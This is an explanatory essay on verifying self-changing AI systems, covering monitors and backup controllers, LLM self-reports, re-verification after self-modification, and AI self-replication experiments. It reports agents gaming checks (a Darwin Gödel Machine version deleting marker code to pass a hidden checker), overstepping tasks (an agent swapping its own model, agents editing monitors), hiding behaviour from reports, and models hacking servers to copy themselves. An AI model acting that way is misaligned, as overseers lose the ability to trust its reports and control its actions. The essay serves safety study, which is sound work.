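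In 2016, the system rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness and whose aircraft was diving at more than 600 knots. By 2019, the Air Force credited it with saving at least seven pilots. Its designers prioritized avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot over preventing collisions, so it waits until a competent pilot would already have pulled up. Its record is strong evidence that a simple backup can work in service, although a pilot, unlike a learning controller, does not change between software versions.

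The American defence research agency DARPA has tried something closer to a changing system. In tests that it described in 2024, AI software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, with safety pilots on board who could switch the AI off. The pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, which is encouraging about the AI but provides little evidence about how well a pilot takeover would work.

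### Ways the backup can fail

Some safety limits are hard to write down. If an AI agent handles refunds, a small program can block any refund larger than the customer's original payment, but no small program can recognise every misleading reply. Developers can use a second language model to judge the replies. Because that model is itself complex and unverified, they can measure how often it detects misleading replies but can't prove that it will catch them all. A monitor for an agent usually has to act before the agent does, because a backup controller can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

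The backup may also be dangerous in some states. Braking is the right response to an obstacle, unless it would stop the vehicle on a level crossing. An insulin pump could return to the doctor's fixed schedule when its learning software misbehaves, but if the patient's glucose is already low, even the normal rate may be too much. Besides checking that the backup works from a normal starting point, the verifier needs to know which states it can recover from, and the monitor has to keep the system within them.

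Repeated switching between controllers is another difficulty. Once the vehicle in the example has stopped just short of the obstacle, its stopping distance is zero and the simplest rule lets the complex controller drive again. The vehicle moves forward, the backup brakes, and the cycle can repeat. In some systems, rapid switching between two controllers can cause instability even when either controller alone would keep the system stable. The usual remedy is to return control to the complex controller only after the system has been well inside the limit for some time, or after a person has approved the return.

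Finally, the complex system may be able to alter the monitor. An agent that can edit files might change a limit because it keeps interrupting the agent's task. Running the monitor on separate hardware, or at least under an account that the agent cannot modify, protects against this. The monitor's inputs need protection too. If the learning software that steers a vehicle also tells the monitor how far the vehicle is from an obstacle, a single error can both cause the danger and hide it. A separate distance sensor would avoid this, as the portable instruments did in the Volkswagen case.

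### Whether a self-aware system can help verify itself

So far, self-awareness has mostly made verification harder. Bellman and colleagues argue that it could also help, because a system that can reason about its own condition may detect a failure that a fixed set of alarms would miss. Such a system can also test itself as often as the risk requires.

They propose three kinds of guarantee for such a system. It should detect, locate and recover from faults, put itself into a safe state when necessary, and preserve the resources it needs for its most essential functions. An insulin pump might detect that its tubing is blocked, fall back to a simple schedule when it receives strange commands, and save enough battery to keep delivering doses until somebody can help.

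Engineers still have to identify the critical failures and decide in advance what the system must never do. Bellman and colleagues also suggest letting the system experiment with unimportant tasks while keeping the critical ones isolated and conventional. If the isolation works, engineers can give the same guarantees for the critical tasks as they could if the system were not self-aware. This seems to be the proposal's most useful idea for verifiers, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the self-aware part of the system.

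The harder problem is that a self-check can be wrong for the same reason as the behaviour it checks. If a pump uses its glucose sensor both to choose doses and to judge whether they worked, a drifting sensor may cause errors in both. Bellman and colleagues recognise a related problem, which is that the system would have to verify its own level of self-awareness to maintain its guarantees. They doubt whether a designer can specify in advance how to do this if experience keeps changing the system's abilities.

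*Towards a Methodology for Self-Verification*, by Lüth, Ring and Drechsler of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), proposes more concretely that electronic systems continue their own formal verification after they leave the factory. This allows more time for the proofs and lets them use information about where each device is working. The design avoids some of the circularity by adding a separate verification system, with its own hardware, which engineers could in principle prove correct and reuse.

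The first example is a controller that turns a light on when it gets dark and off when it has been bright for a while. Its state has an 8-bit light reading, one bit for the lamp and three 8-bit settings, so there are 2<sup>33</sup> (about 8.6 billion) combinations. But the settings rarely change, so if the device repeats the proof whenever somebody changes one, each proof has to cover only the 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations of the reading and the lamp.

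The same idea would suit an adaptive pump, whose learned settings change much less often than its glucose readings. However, Lüth and colleagues find that a device can prove only *local* properties while it runs, meaning those that relate one state to the next. Engineers still have to prove properties of the whole history before release. In a larger example, with up to 256 each of lamps, light sensors, switches and presence detectors, fixing the settings still leaves 2<sup>2816</sup> combinations. No device can check those one by one, so its built-in verifier would need a compact form of automated reasoning.

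### How far to trust a language model's account of itself

Operators can ask an AI agent in ordinary language whether it followed its instructions. The evidence suggests that its answers are somewhat informative but a poor substitute for outside checks.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. It made no false reports in 100 trials with nothing inserted.

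Suppose a monitor relied on such reports, with these error rates, and the chance of a fault was 10% beforehand. If the model reports no problem, the chance falls only to 8.2%. If it reports one, the chance rises to at least 43%, even if the true false-alarm rate is 3%, which is about the highest rate that is plausible after 100 trials with no false alarms. A reported problem would therefore be well worth investigating, but the lack of a report would be only weak evidence that there was no fault.

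Models can also give a convincing but false account of how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it did the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

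The reasoning a model writes before its answer is not a complete record either. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Some evidence does suggest that models can describe their own habits. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models to make risky economic choices without describing the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. But Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, examined 21 open models and found no sign that they had special access to their own workings. A model's answers about sentences predicted its own internal probabilities no better than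 they predicted those of a very similar model. The two results are compatible, since a model might learn some general facts about its habits without being able to inspect a particular calculation.

Training may make the reports more useful. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer, and rewarding it for honesty regardless of how good the answer was. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it about 4.4% of the time on average. That rate is low enough for confessions to help developers find problems, but far too high to meet a requirement of one failure in 10,000. The tests also can't establish what a model would confess if it had learned to hide its behaviour from their designers.

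In the 2026 work on test awareness, a model's remarks were a poor indicator of whether it had recognised a test, which is another reason for caution.

These findings suggest designing the switch so that an agent's report of a problem can trigger the backup, but its report that everything is fine can never prevent the backup from taking over.

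## Verifying again after the system has changed itself

A monitor and a backup limit the harm a changed system can do, but they don't replace the evidence undermined by the change. If an insulin pump rewrites its planning rules, or an AI agent alters its own code, weights or memory, somebody has to work out which earlier proofs and tests still apply. Repeating all of them after every change would be safe, but a pump that adapts every few nights would rarely finish the tests before its next change.

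### Working out what a change affects

A verifier can follow five steps:

1. Record the change, saving the old and new versions of everything that can affect behaviour, including stored memory and adaptation rules.
2. Identify the claims that depended on the changed part.
3. Keep the evidence for the other claims, along with any proof that still covers the new version.
4. Repeat the remaining proofs and tests before the new version goes into use.
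5. Approve the new version if every claim holds, and otherwise restore the old one.

The system should not be able to alter the recording program, because it may change more than anyone asked it to. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that an agent in a test by the AI lab Irregular replaced the model it ran on, although it had been told only to fix an application.

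Engineers call the second step change-impact analysis. Suppose the pump learns a new rule for planning its night-time rate:

| Claim | What it depends on | After the new planning rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays between 0.6 and 1.2 units an hour | A separate program that limits the rate | Keep the old proof |
| The pump never skips or repeats a dose while changing its schedule | The program that writes the schedule | Keep the old proof |
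| The pump reconsiders a raised rate within two nights of normal readings | The planning rule | Prove it again |
| Fewer than 1% of 60-night histories include a failure | The whole pump | Test it again |

The table is correct only if the parts are separate. A planning rule that takes longer to run could delay the program that limits the rate, even though neither refers to the other. If the verifier cannot rule out such a link, it should not rely on the old proof.

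Changing an AI agent's weights can alter its response to any input, so most earlier test results no longer apply, though the old runs may still provide some statistical evidence. But a separate program that blocks refunds above the original payment works as before, whatever the weights are. Designers can therefore make later verification much easier by putting the most important limits into small parts that the system cannot change.

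Sometimes the claims themselves go out of date. *The vision of self-evolving computing systems* proposes systems that respond to new goals and unforeseen conditions by redesigning themselves. An "evolutionary engine" would experiment on a model of the system in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, until the model satisfied the new conditions. The sandbox can help verify the new design, but somebody still has to validate the new goals.

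The copy saved for restoring the old version has to include the stored state as well as the code. Otherwise, the pump could go back to its old planning rule but keep the schedule that the new rule wrote, a combination that nobody has tested.

### Reusing a proof for a changed neural network

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that uses the proof for one network to speed up the proof for an updated version. IVAN works mainly on networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

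To prove that an output never falls below some limit, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the output over a range of inputs. If a unit's input could be positive or negative, the verifier has to approximate that unit, and the bound may be too low to complete the proof. If so, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and tries again. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the lower bound for every case at the end of a branch is at or above the limit.

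In a worked example with four ReLU units, the output must stay at or above −14. The verifier's first lower bound on the output is 7 too low to prove this, so it splits the problem into cases. After four splits, it has five cases that together cover every input, and it has calculated nine bounds. The researchers then change the weights slightly. Proving the requirement from scratch for the new network would take another nine calculations, but starting from the five final cases of the old proof takes only five. IVAN first removes a split from the old proof that did little to improve the bounds, which reduces the number to three.

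IVAN recalculates the bound for every remaining case on the new network, so an unsuitable old tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make networks run faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. For all five image classifiers, the gain was smaller with 8-bit rounding, which changes the weights more. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) likewise finds that a large enough change can leave little of the old proof to reuse, and may even add work.

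When only the last layer changes, the old proof may cover the new network without any new calculation. Let *m* be the margin by which the old proof met the requirement, *η* the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer, and *c* the size of the list of numbers that defines the requirement. A change of overall size *δ* in the weights can lower the result by at most *cηδ*, so the requirement still holds if

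*δ* ≤ *m*/(*cη*).

With *m* = 2, *η* = 50 and *c* = 1, the old proof covers any change up to 0.04.

Sometimes the requirement changes even though the network stays the same, for example when a doctor narrows the range of permitted doses. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers this case by reusing the combinations of splits that an earlier proof ruled out.

These results are useful for small controllers. The largest network in the IVAN tests had 9,508 units, and the requirements were simple inequalities. A language model is far larger, and a requirement such as "never mislead a customer" is hard to write as an inequality.

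### What no checker can decide

Faster computers will not remove every limit on proof. Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, so a checker can easily tell whether a program is shorter than 1,000 lines.

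*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no gate for self-made changes can always reach a decision while approving every improvement and nothing else. Suppose such a gate exists, the present program outputs 0, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. A candidate program could run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate approves the candidate, it has approved a program that is no better than the present one. If it rejects the candidate, it has blocked an improvement.

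Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, but they also show that a gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is impossible. So is a search program that only has to find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one.

Engineers can avoid the contradiction by allowing the gate to reject some safe candidates. A gate that rejects every candidate it cannot prove safe will reject the one that causes the contradiction, and the only loss is a possible improvement.

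They can also restrict the changes. If the pump may choose only rates between 0.6 and 1.2 in steps of 0.05, there are 13 possible changes, and a verifier can check them all before release. Setting separate rates for four parts of the night gives 13<sup>4</sup> = 28,561 combinations, which is still few enough to check. A list of four numbers cannot run the gate on itself, so the argument doesn't apply.

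A third option is to judge each candidate by what it does within a fixed time. Moser and colleagues prove that trying every proposal will then find an improvement if one exists, provided the number of proposals is limited. But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and a program that scores well can still behave badly afterwards.

### The Gödel machine

Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even when finding one is not. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this fact in his design for a self-improving program, the Gödel machine. The machine has axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and its utility, which is a numerical measure of success. While its ordinary program runs, another part of the code searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would increase the machine's expected utility. If the search finds one, the machine makes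 the rewrite. It can also replace the proof searcher this way, because the searcher is part of its code.

The strictest possible rule is to accept a change only after proving that it will help, but nobody has found a practical way to follow it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an extra testing tool for a programming agent. The tool looks useful, but it may confuse the agent if it was built for a different setup, and no one knows how to prove in advance whether it will help.

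The axioms are a further weakness. To prove that a new rule will improve glucose control, the pump would need axioms about how the patient's body responds to insulin, and those would come from measurements. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. I agree about claims concerning the patient, but a proof that the software never exceeds 1.2 units an hour depends much less on such assumptions.

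### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even with perfect axioms, a machine that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proof. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If *T* proves the statement "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* also proves *X*.

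Suppose machine A acts only when it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe, and it wants to hand over to machine B, which follows the same rule:

1. A cannot foresee every action that B will take, so it needs a general guarantee that any action is safe if *T* proves it safe.
2. To get this guarantee, A must prove "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action, including dangerous ones.
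3. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every action is safe, and A's proofs would be worthless.

A machine can still approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. But if each generation has to use a weaker system than the last, a machine that starts ten levels up runs out of levels after ten changes. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, researchers on AI safety, named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

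Responses to this obstacle give up different things. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that a machine cannot affirm even the soundness of its present reasoning, and suggests restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

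Another reply is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties when they change.

For most engineers, the obstacle seems less urgent than the lack of good axioms. It arises when a system must approve its successor's reasoning in general. A separate, fixed checker doesn't have to do that, because it can prove that a limit on the pump's rate still works after a particular change without trusting anything the new planning software might prove. The obstacle would return if the system could also replace the checker.

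### Agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one simple programming agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The language model stays fixed. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

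After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The improvements also carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

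The Polyglot result also shows a problem with choosing the version with the highest score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the researchers used to compare versions, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was not obviously easier. The highest of many noisy scores is often partly luck, so a verifier should retest the winner on tasks that were not used to choose it.

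In a separate experiment, the researchers set the system to fix a fault in which the language model sometimes made up a command and its result instead of using a tool. The agent's code added markers when it really used a tool, and a hidden checker searched the model's ordinary text for copies of these markers, which would reveal an imitation. One version cheated by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes. The model could still make up tool use, but the checker could no longer detect it. The second-best version scored 1.67 without cheating.

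Zhang and colleagues hid the checker because they had found that agents cheated in this way more often when they could read it. Change-impact analysis would also have exposed the problem. The score depended on the code that wrote the markers, so it was no longer valid evidence once the agent had changed that code.

Some other systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while it works on a task. Revising tools during a task leaves little time to test a new version before the agent uses it, so a verifier has to rely more on fixed limits around the agent.

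### When learning makes an agent less safe

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments measured only programming skill. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked what happens to an agent's safety when it changes to perform better. They studied changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow (how an agent organises the steps of a task), and called harmful unintended changes "misevolution".

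In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through three rounds of programming tasks and stored the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Its weights had not changed, so a verifier who checked only for new weights would have missed the drop in refusals.

In another experiment, software optimised an agent's workflow for programming, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. It tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. Repeating the refusal test revealed the problem, which a reviewer would probably have missed by only reading the change.

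The decline can be gradual or sudden. When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, their safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth round, then suddenly worsened. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The customer-service result comes from only ten test questions at each point, but it suggests that a verifier should test after unusual events as well as at regular intervals.

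Shao and colleagues' results on tools provide less evidence about the effects of change. On average, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of outside programs that contained hidden malicious code. These weaknesses are serious, but an agent with fixed software could have them too.

Repairs only partly restored safety. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Restoring a complete copy of the earlier version, if the verifier has one, is therefore likely to work better than repairing the new one.

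### A limit on mistaken approvals

Each acceptance test has some chance of approving a bad change, so the chance of approving at least one grows with the number of bad changes proposed. If a test approves 5% of bad changes and the system proposes 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%, assuming the test's errors are independent.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses this with an architecture called SEA. The base model stays fixed, and the agent can change only the harness, which is the versioned software around the model, and a small add-on that steers the model. Each change must pass a statistical test that draws on a fixed error budget and produces a certificate that others can audit. Because the test is "anytime-valid", the tester can check the results after every run and stop at any point without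 invalidating the stated error rate, which an ordinary plan of 300 runs doesn't allow.

The simplest way to set such a budget is to divide it equally among the changes. To keep the total chance of a mistaken approval at 5% over 100 changes, the gate can allow 0.05% for each. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% then takes about 760 clean runs per change instead of 300. The budget covers only the properties that the gate measures, so a gate that tested only programming skill would have missed the fall in refusals.

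### Proofs, tests and slow drift

Proof and testing have different costs and miss different things:

| | Proof before each change | Acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs | A precise requirement and a model of the changed part | Suitable tasks and a reliable way to score them |
| Cost in the examples above | Often seconds or minutes for a small neural network | About two weeks for one SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine |
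| What it covers | Every case in the model | Cases similar to the tests |
| What it misses | Errors in the model and anything the requirement omits | Rare failures, properties nobody measured and cheating |

Both can also miss slow drift. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each change lowers this by one percentage point. A gate that compares each version with the previous one on 200 requests will usually find no significant difference and approve the change. After 20 approved changes, the agent refuses only 79%.

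Comparing each new version with the original would probably reveal the drop after about five changes. A fixed minimum, such as 98%, is better still because it stays the same no matter how many times the system changes.

Small changes can also add up to more than a proof covers. In the neural-network example, the old proof covered changes of up to 0.04 in the last layer. Five changes of 0.01 are each within that limit, but together they can reach 0.05. The verifier has to measure the total change from the network in the original proof, or calculate a new margin each time.

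Neither precaution helps if the gate measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which the score within the time limit rises at every step while the true score falls. The same could happen with a pump whose gate simulated only 30 nights. Each new rule might improve control over those nights but worsen it over the following months, and the gate would approve every one. A laboratory blood test every three months could reveal the decline, because it measures the patient's average glucose without relying on the pump or the gate.

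## Verifying systems that copy themselves

A verifier has one new version to check when a system changes itself. If the system copies itself, the verifier also has to find out whether the copies match the original, how many there will be and how they affect one another. For example, if the AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop can start another copy of itself whenever the queue gets long, the verifier cannot answer any of these questions by testing a single agent.

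### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann described a self-reproducing machine with four parts:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which operates the constructor and the copier in turn
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

The controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then has the copier duplicate the description and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then copy itself in the same way. The description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would require an endless series of nested descriptions, because the copier duplicates it separately.

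A self-copying machine uses its description both as instructions and as data to copy, and a mistake has different effects in each case. If the constructor fits a part badly, the new machine is faulty, but its description is still correct, so its own offspring may be normal. If the copier makes a mistake, the new machine works normally, because the constructor built it from the original description. The fault first appears in that machine's offspring, and every later generation inherits it. A verifier who tests how a new copy behaves will miss this error unless they also compare its description with the original.

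An error in the description of the constructor or copier will often end the lineage. Von Neumann also allowed the description to include extra machinery that plays no part in reproduction, and errors there can spread through copies that still reproduce. The shop agent's refund limit is extra machinery of this kind, so an agent that lost it could still copy itself.

Even rare copying errors accumulate over many generations. If each copy has a 0.001 probability of error, the chance that a lineage is unchanged after 1,000 generations is 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 37%. A growing population reaches a similar risk much sooner. If every unit makes one copy a day, one unit becomes 1,024 in ten days, and the chance that all 1,023 copies are correct is about 36%.

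Language models can also be designed to reproduce inexactly. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested small models that copied and mutated their own weights, taught a new model from samples of their own output, or wrote a "genome" for training their offspring. Selection improved the models and lowered their mutation rates. Unlike an organism, a language model can lower its mutation rate to zero. That may limit its evolution, but it would help a verifier, because evidence about the parent's weights would then apply to the offspring's. A model taught from samples is a new model, and a verifier should test it as one. Hintze considers reproduction by teaching technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

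### Physical replicators and the help they need

No physical machine has yet carried out the whole of von Neumann's scheme from raw materials. The best-known examples depend heavily on people:

| System | What it does itself | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| RepRap, a 3D printer that first reproduced its printed parts in 2008 | Prints many of its own plastic parts | Motors, electronics, metal parts and assembly |
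| Cube robots at Cornell University (2005) | A tower of four cubes stacks four more into a matching tower | Finished cubes, already programmed, at fixed pick-up points |
| Clusters of frog cells (2021) | Push loose cells into piles, some of which become new clusters | The first clusters and fresh loose cells |

*Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms*, by Sam Kriegman and colleagues, describes clusters of frog cells that make new clusters like themselves. Cells from frog embryos formed small spheres that swam using beating hairs on their surface. When the researchers put the spheres in a dish of loose cells, the spheres swept the cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming spheres. The process soon died out, but the researchers used a computer search to find that C-shaped parents could keep it going for more generations.

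The C-shaped parents produced spheres, so the offspring did not inherit the shape that made their parents better at reproducing. The frog's DNA does not specify that shape, and the clusters had no other description of it to copy. Shape therefore could not evolve as it could in von Neumann's scheme. The clusters do reproduce, but they stop when the researchers stop supplying cells.

### How many copies there will be

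Let *m* be the average number of further copies that each unit makes before it stops working or somebody removes it. If *m* = 0.9, one unit leads on average to 0.9 copies, those lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If *m* rises to 0.99, the total rises to 100. Above 1, the sum has no limit, but an individual lineage may still die out by chance. Let *q* be the probability that it does. A lineage dies out only if the lineage of every copy dies out too. If the number of copies per unit follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events, this gives

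*q* = *e*<sup>*m*(*q* − 1)</sup>.

For *m* = 1.1, the solution is *q* ≈ 0.82, so about 82% of lineages die out. The other 18% keep growing until they run out of resources or something else stops them.

Small trials can therefore mislead. If a tester starts ten separate lineages with *m* = 1.1, there is a 14% chance that all ten die out. The tester could not easily tell from their size that *m* was above 1, because lineages that die out reach about 11 units on average, compared with 10 when *m* = 0.9. But if somebody released 20 of these units at once, there would be a 98% chance that at least one lineage kept growing.

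Counting the copies each unit makes is better than waiting to see whether lineages die out. If the mean number of copies per unit, *m*, is about 0.9, a tester needs about 350 units to estimate it to within ±0.1 at 95% confidence.

The result also depends on where the units are, because that affects how quickly they are removed. A unit that makes 0.1 copies a day has an *m* of 0.9 if somebody removes it after nine days and 1.1 if they remove it after eleven. The verifier therefore has to examine the people and systems that remove copies, as well as the software.

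### A misjudged copying rule in 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. On each machine it reached, the program checked whether a copy was already running. Morris worried that administrators would stop the program by making their machines falsely report a running copy, so he programmed it to ignore such reports one time in seven.

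If a program always accepts a machine's answer that it already has a copy, it stops copying itself once every reachable machine has one. Under Morris's rule of ignoring that answer one time in seven, a copy that visits *v* machines leaves *v*/7 new copies on average, so the number keeps growing if *v* is greater than seven. Machines accumulated copies until they slowed down or crashed. A common estimate, little more than a guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers. The court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how many times copies would query the same machine.

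A test on one or two computers might not have exposed the fault, because the fault depended on how many visits each machine received. A closed test network would have had to keep running for some time after every machine had a copy.

### Whether AI models can copy themselves

To make a working copy of itself in these experiments, an AI model has to put its weights on another machine, install the software that runs them and start the agent program around them. Most researchers have told models to do this and measured how often they succeed, so their results provide little evidence of how often models would try it unprompted.

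The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) separately tests the skills a model needs to copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Palisade, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 6.7% of independent attempts would reach 50%, so these scores do not show that the model could reliably complete all the steps in a row.

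Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole self-copying sequence. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that in an early study, one model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and another did so in nine of ten. The article stresses that the models were following instructions. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* calls the study a rather crude attempt with few trials.

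Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, again with ten trials each. They gave each model access to the target machine, basic software and a program for issuing commands, but no list of steps. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. With ten trials, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%.

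Pan and colleagues define a replica as having the same functionality as the original, but they counted a trial as a success if the new model and agent program were running and answered queries. Passing that test is good evidence that a copy exists, but weaker evidence that it functions like the original. A verifier could check this by giving the original and the copy the same tasks and comparing the results.

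Palisade removed some of the help. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the model had to gain access to a deliberately vulnerable server before copying anything. The instructions named the server and told the model to put a copy there. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused:

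| Model doing the copying | Model copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Refusals made a large difference to some results. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 7%.

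Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make copies. The success rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed at each step, so the experiment can't show whether the rate fell because the copies got worse or because the targets changed. In most runs, the researchers also started the later steps from a saved, working copy. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three further machines in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help after the first prompt. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't measure how often one succeeds.

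A low success rate doesn't guarantee that a lineage will die out, because each copy can try more than once. At a 6% success rate, a copy that makes 17 attempts produces about one further copy on average. Successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes in these tests, so 17 attempts at that pace would take less than a day. The number of suitable machines a copy could find matters more. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough processors is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

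Estimates of how fast a system could spread depend heavily on whether its copies succeed as often as the original. In Palisade's public simulator, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours if targets are unlimited, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, which reports that the researchers present the figure as an upper limit. The total would be similar if every copy tried once every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time, since 1.81<sup>16</sup> ≈ 13,300. But the copies in the experiment ran Qwen, which succeeded 19% of the time. If one Opus agent succeeded 81% of the time and its copies succeeded at Qwen's rate, the total after twelve hours would be about 65.

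Security specialists have questioned how well the tests represent real networks. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, described the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases" and said that sending 100 GB to each new machine would be very conspicuous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems, calling the result "more a worm with a planner attached". Both criticisms seem fair, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked normal defences. The results are better evidence about whether a model can install a working copy of itself after gaining access than about how far it would spread.

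### Copies on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on whether models could spread through cheap devices such as television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence.

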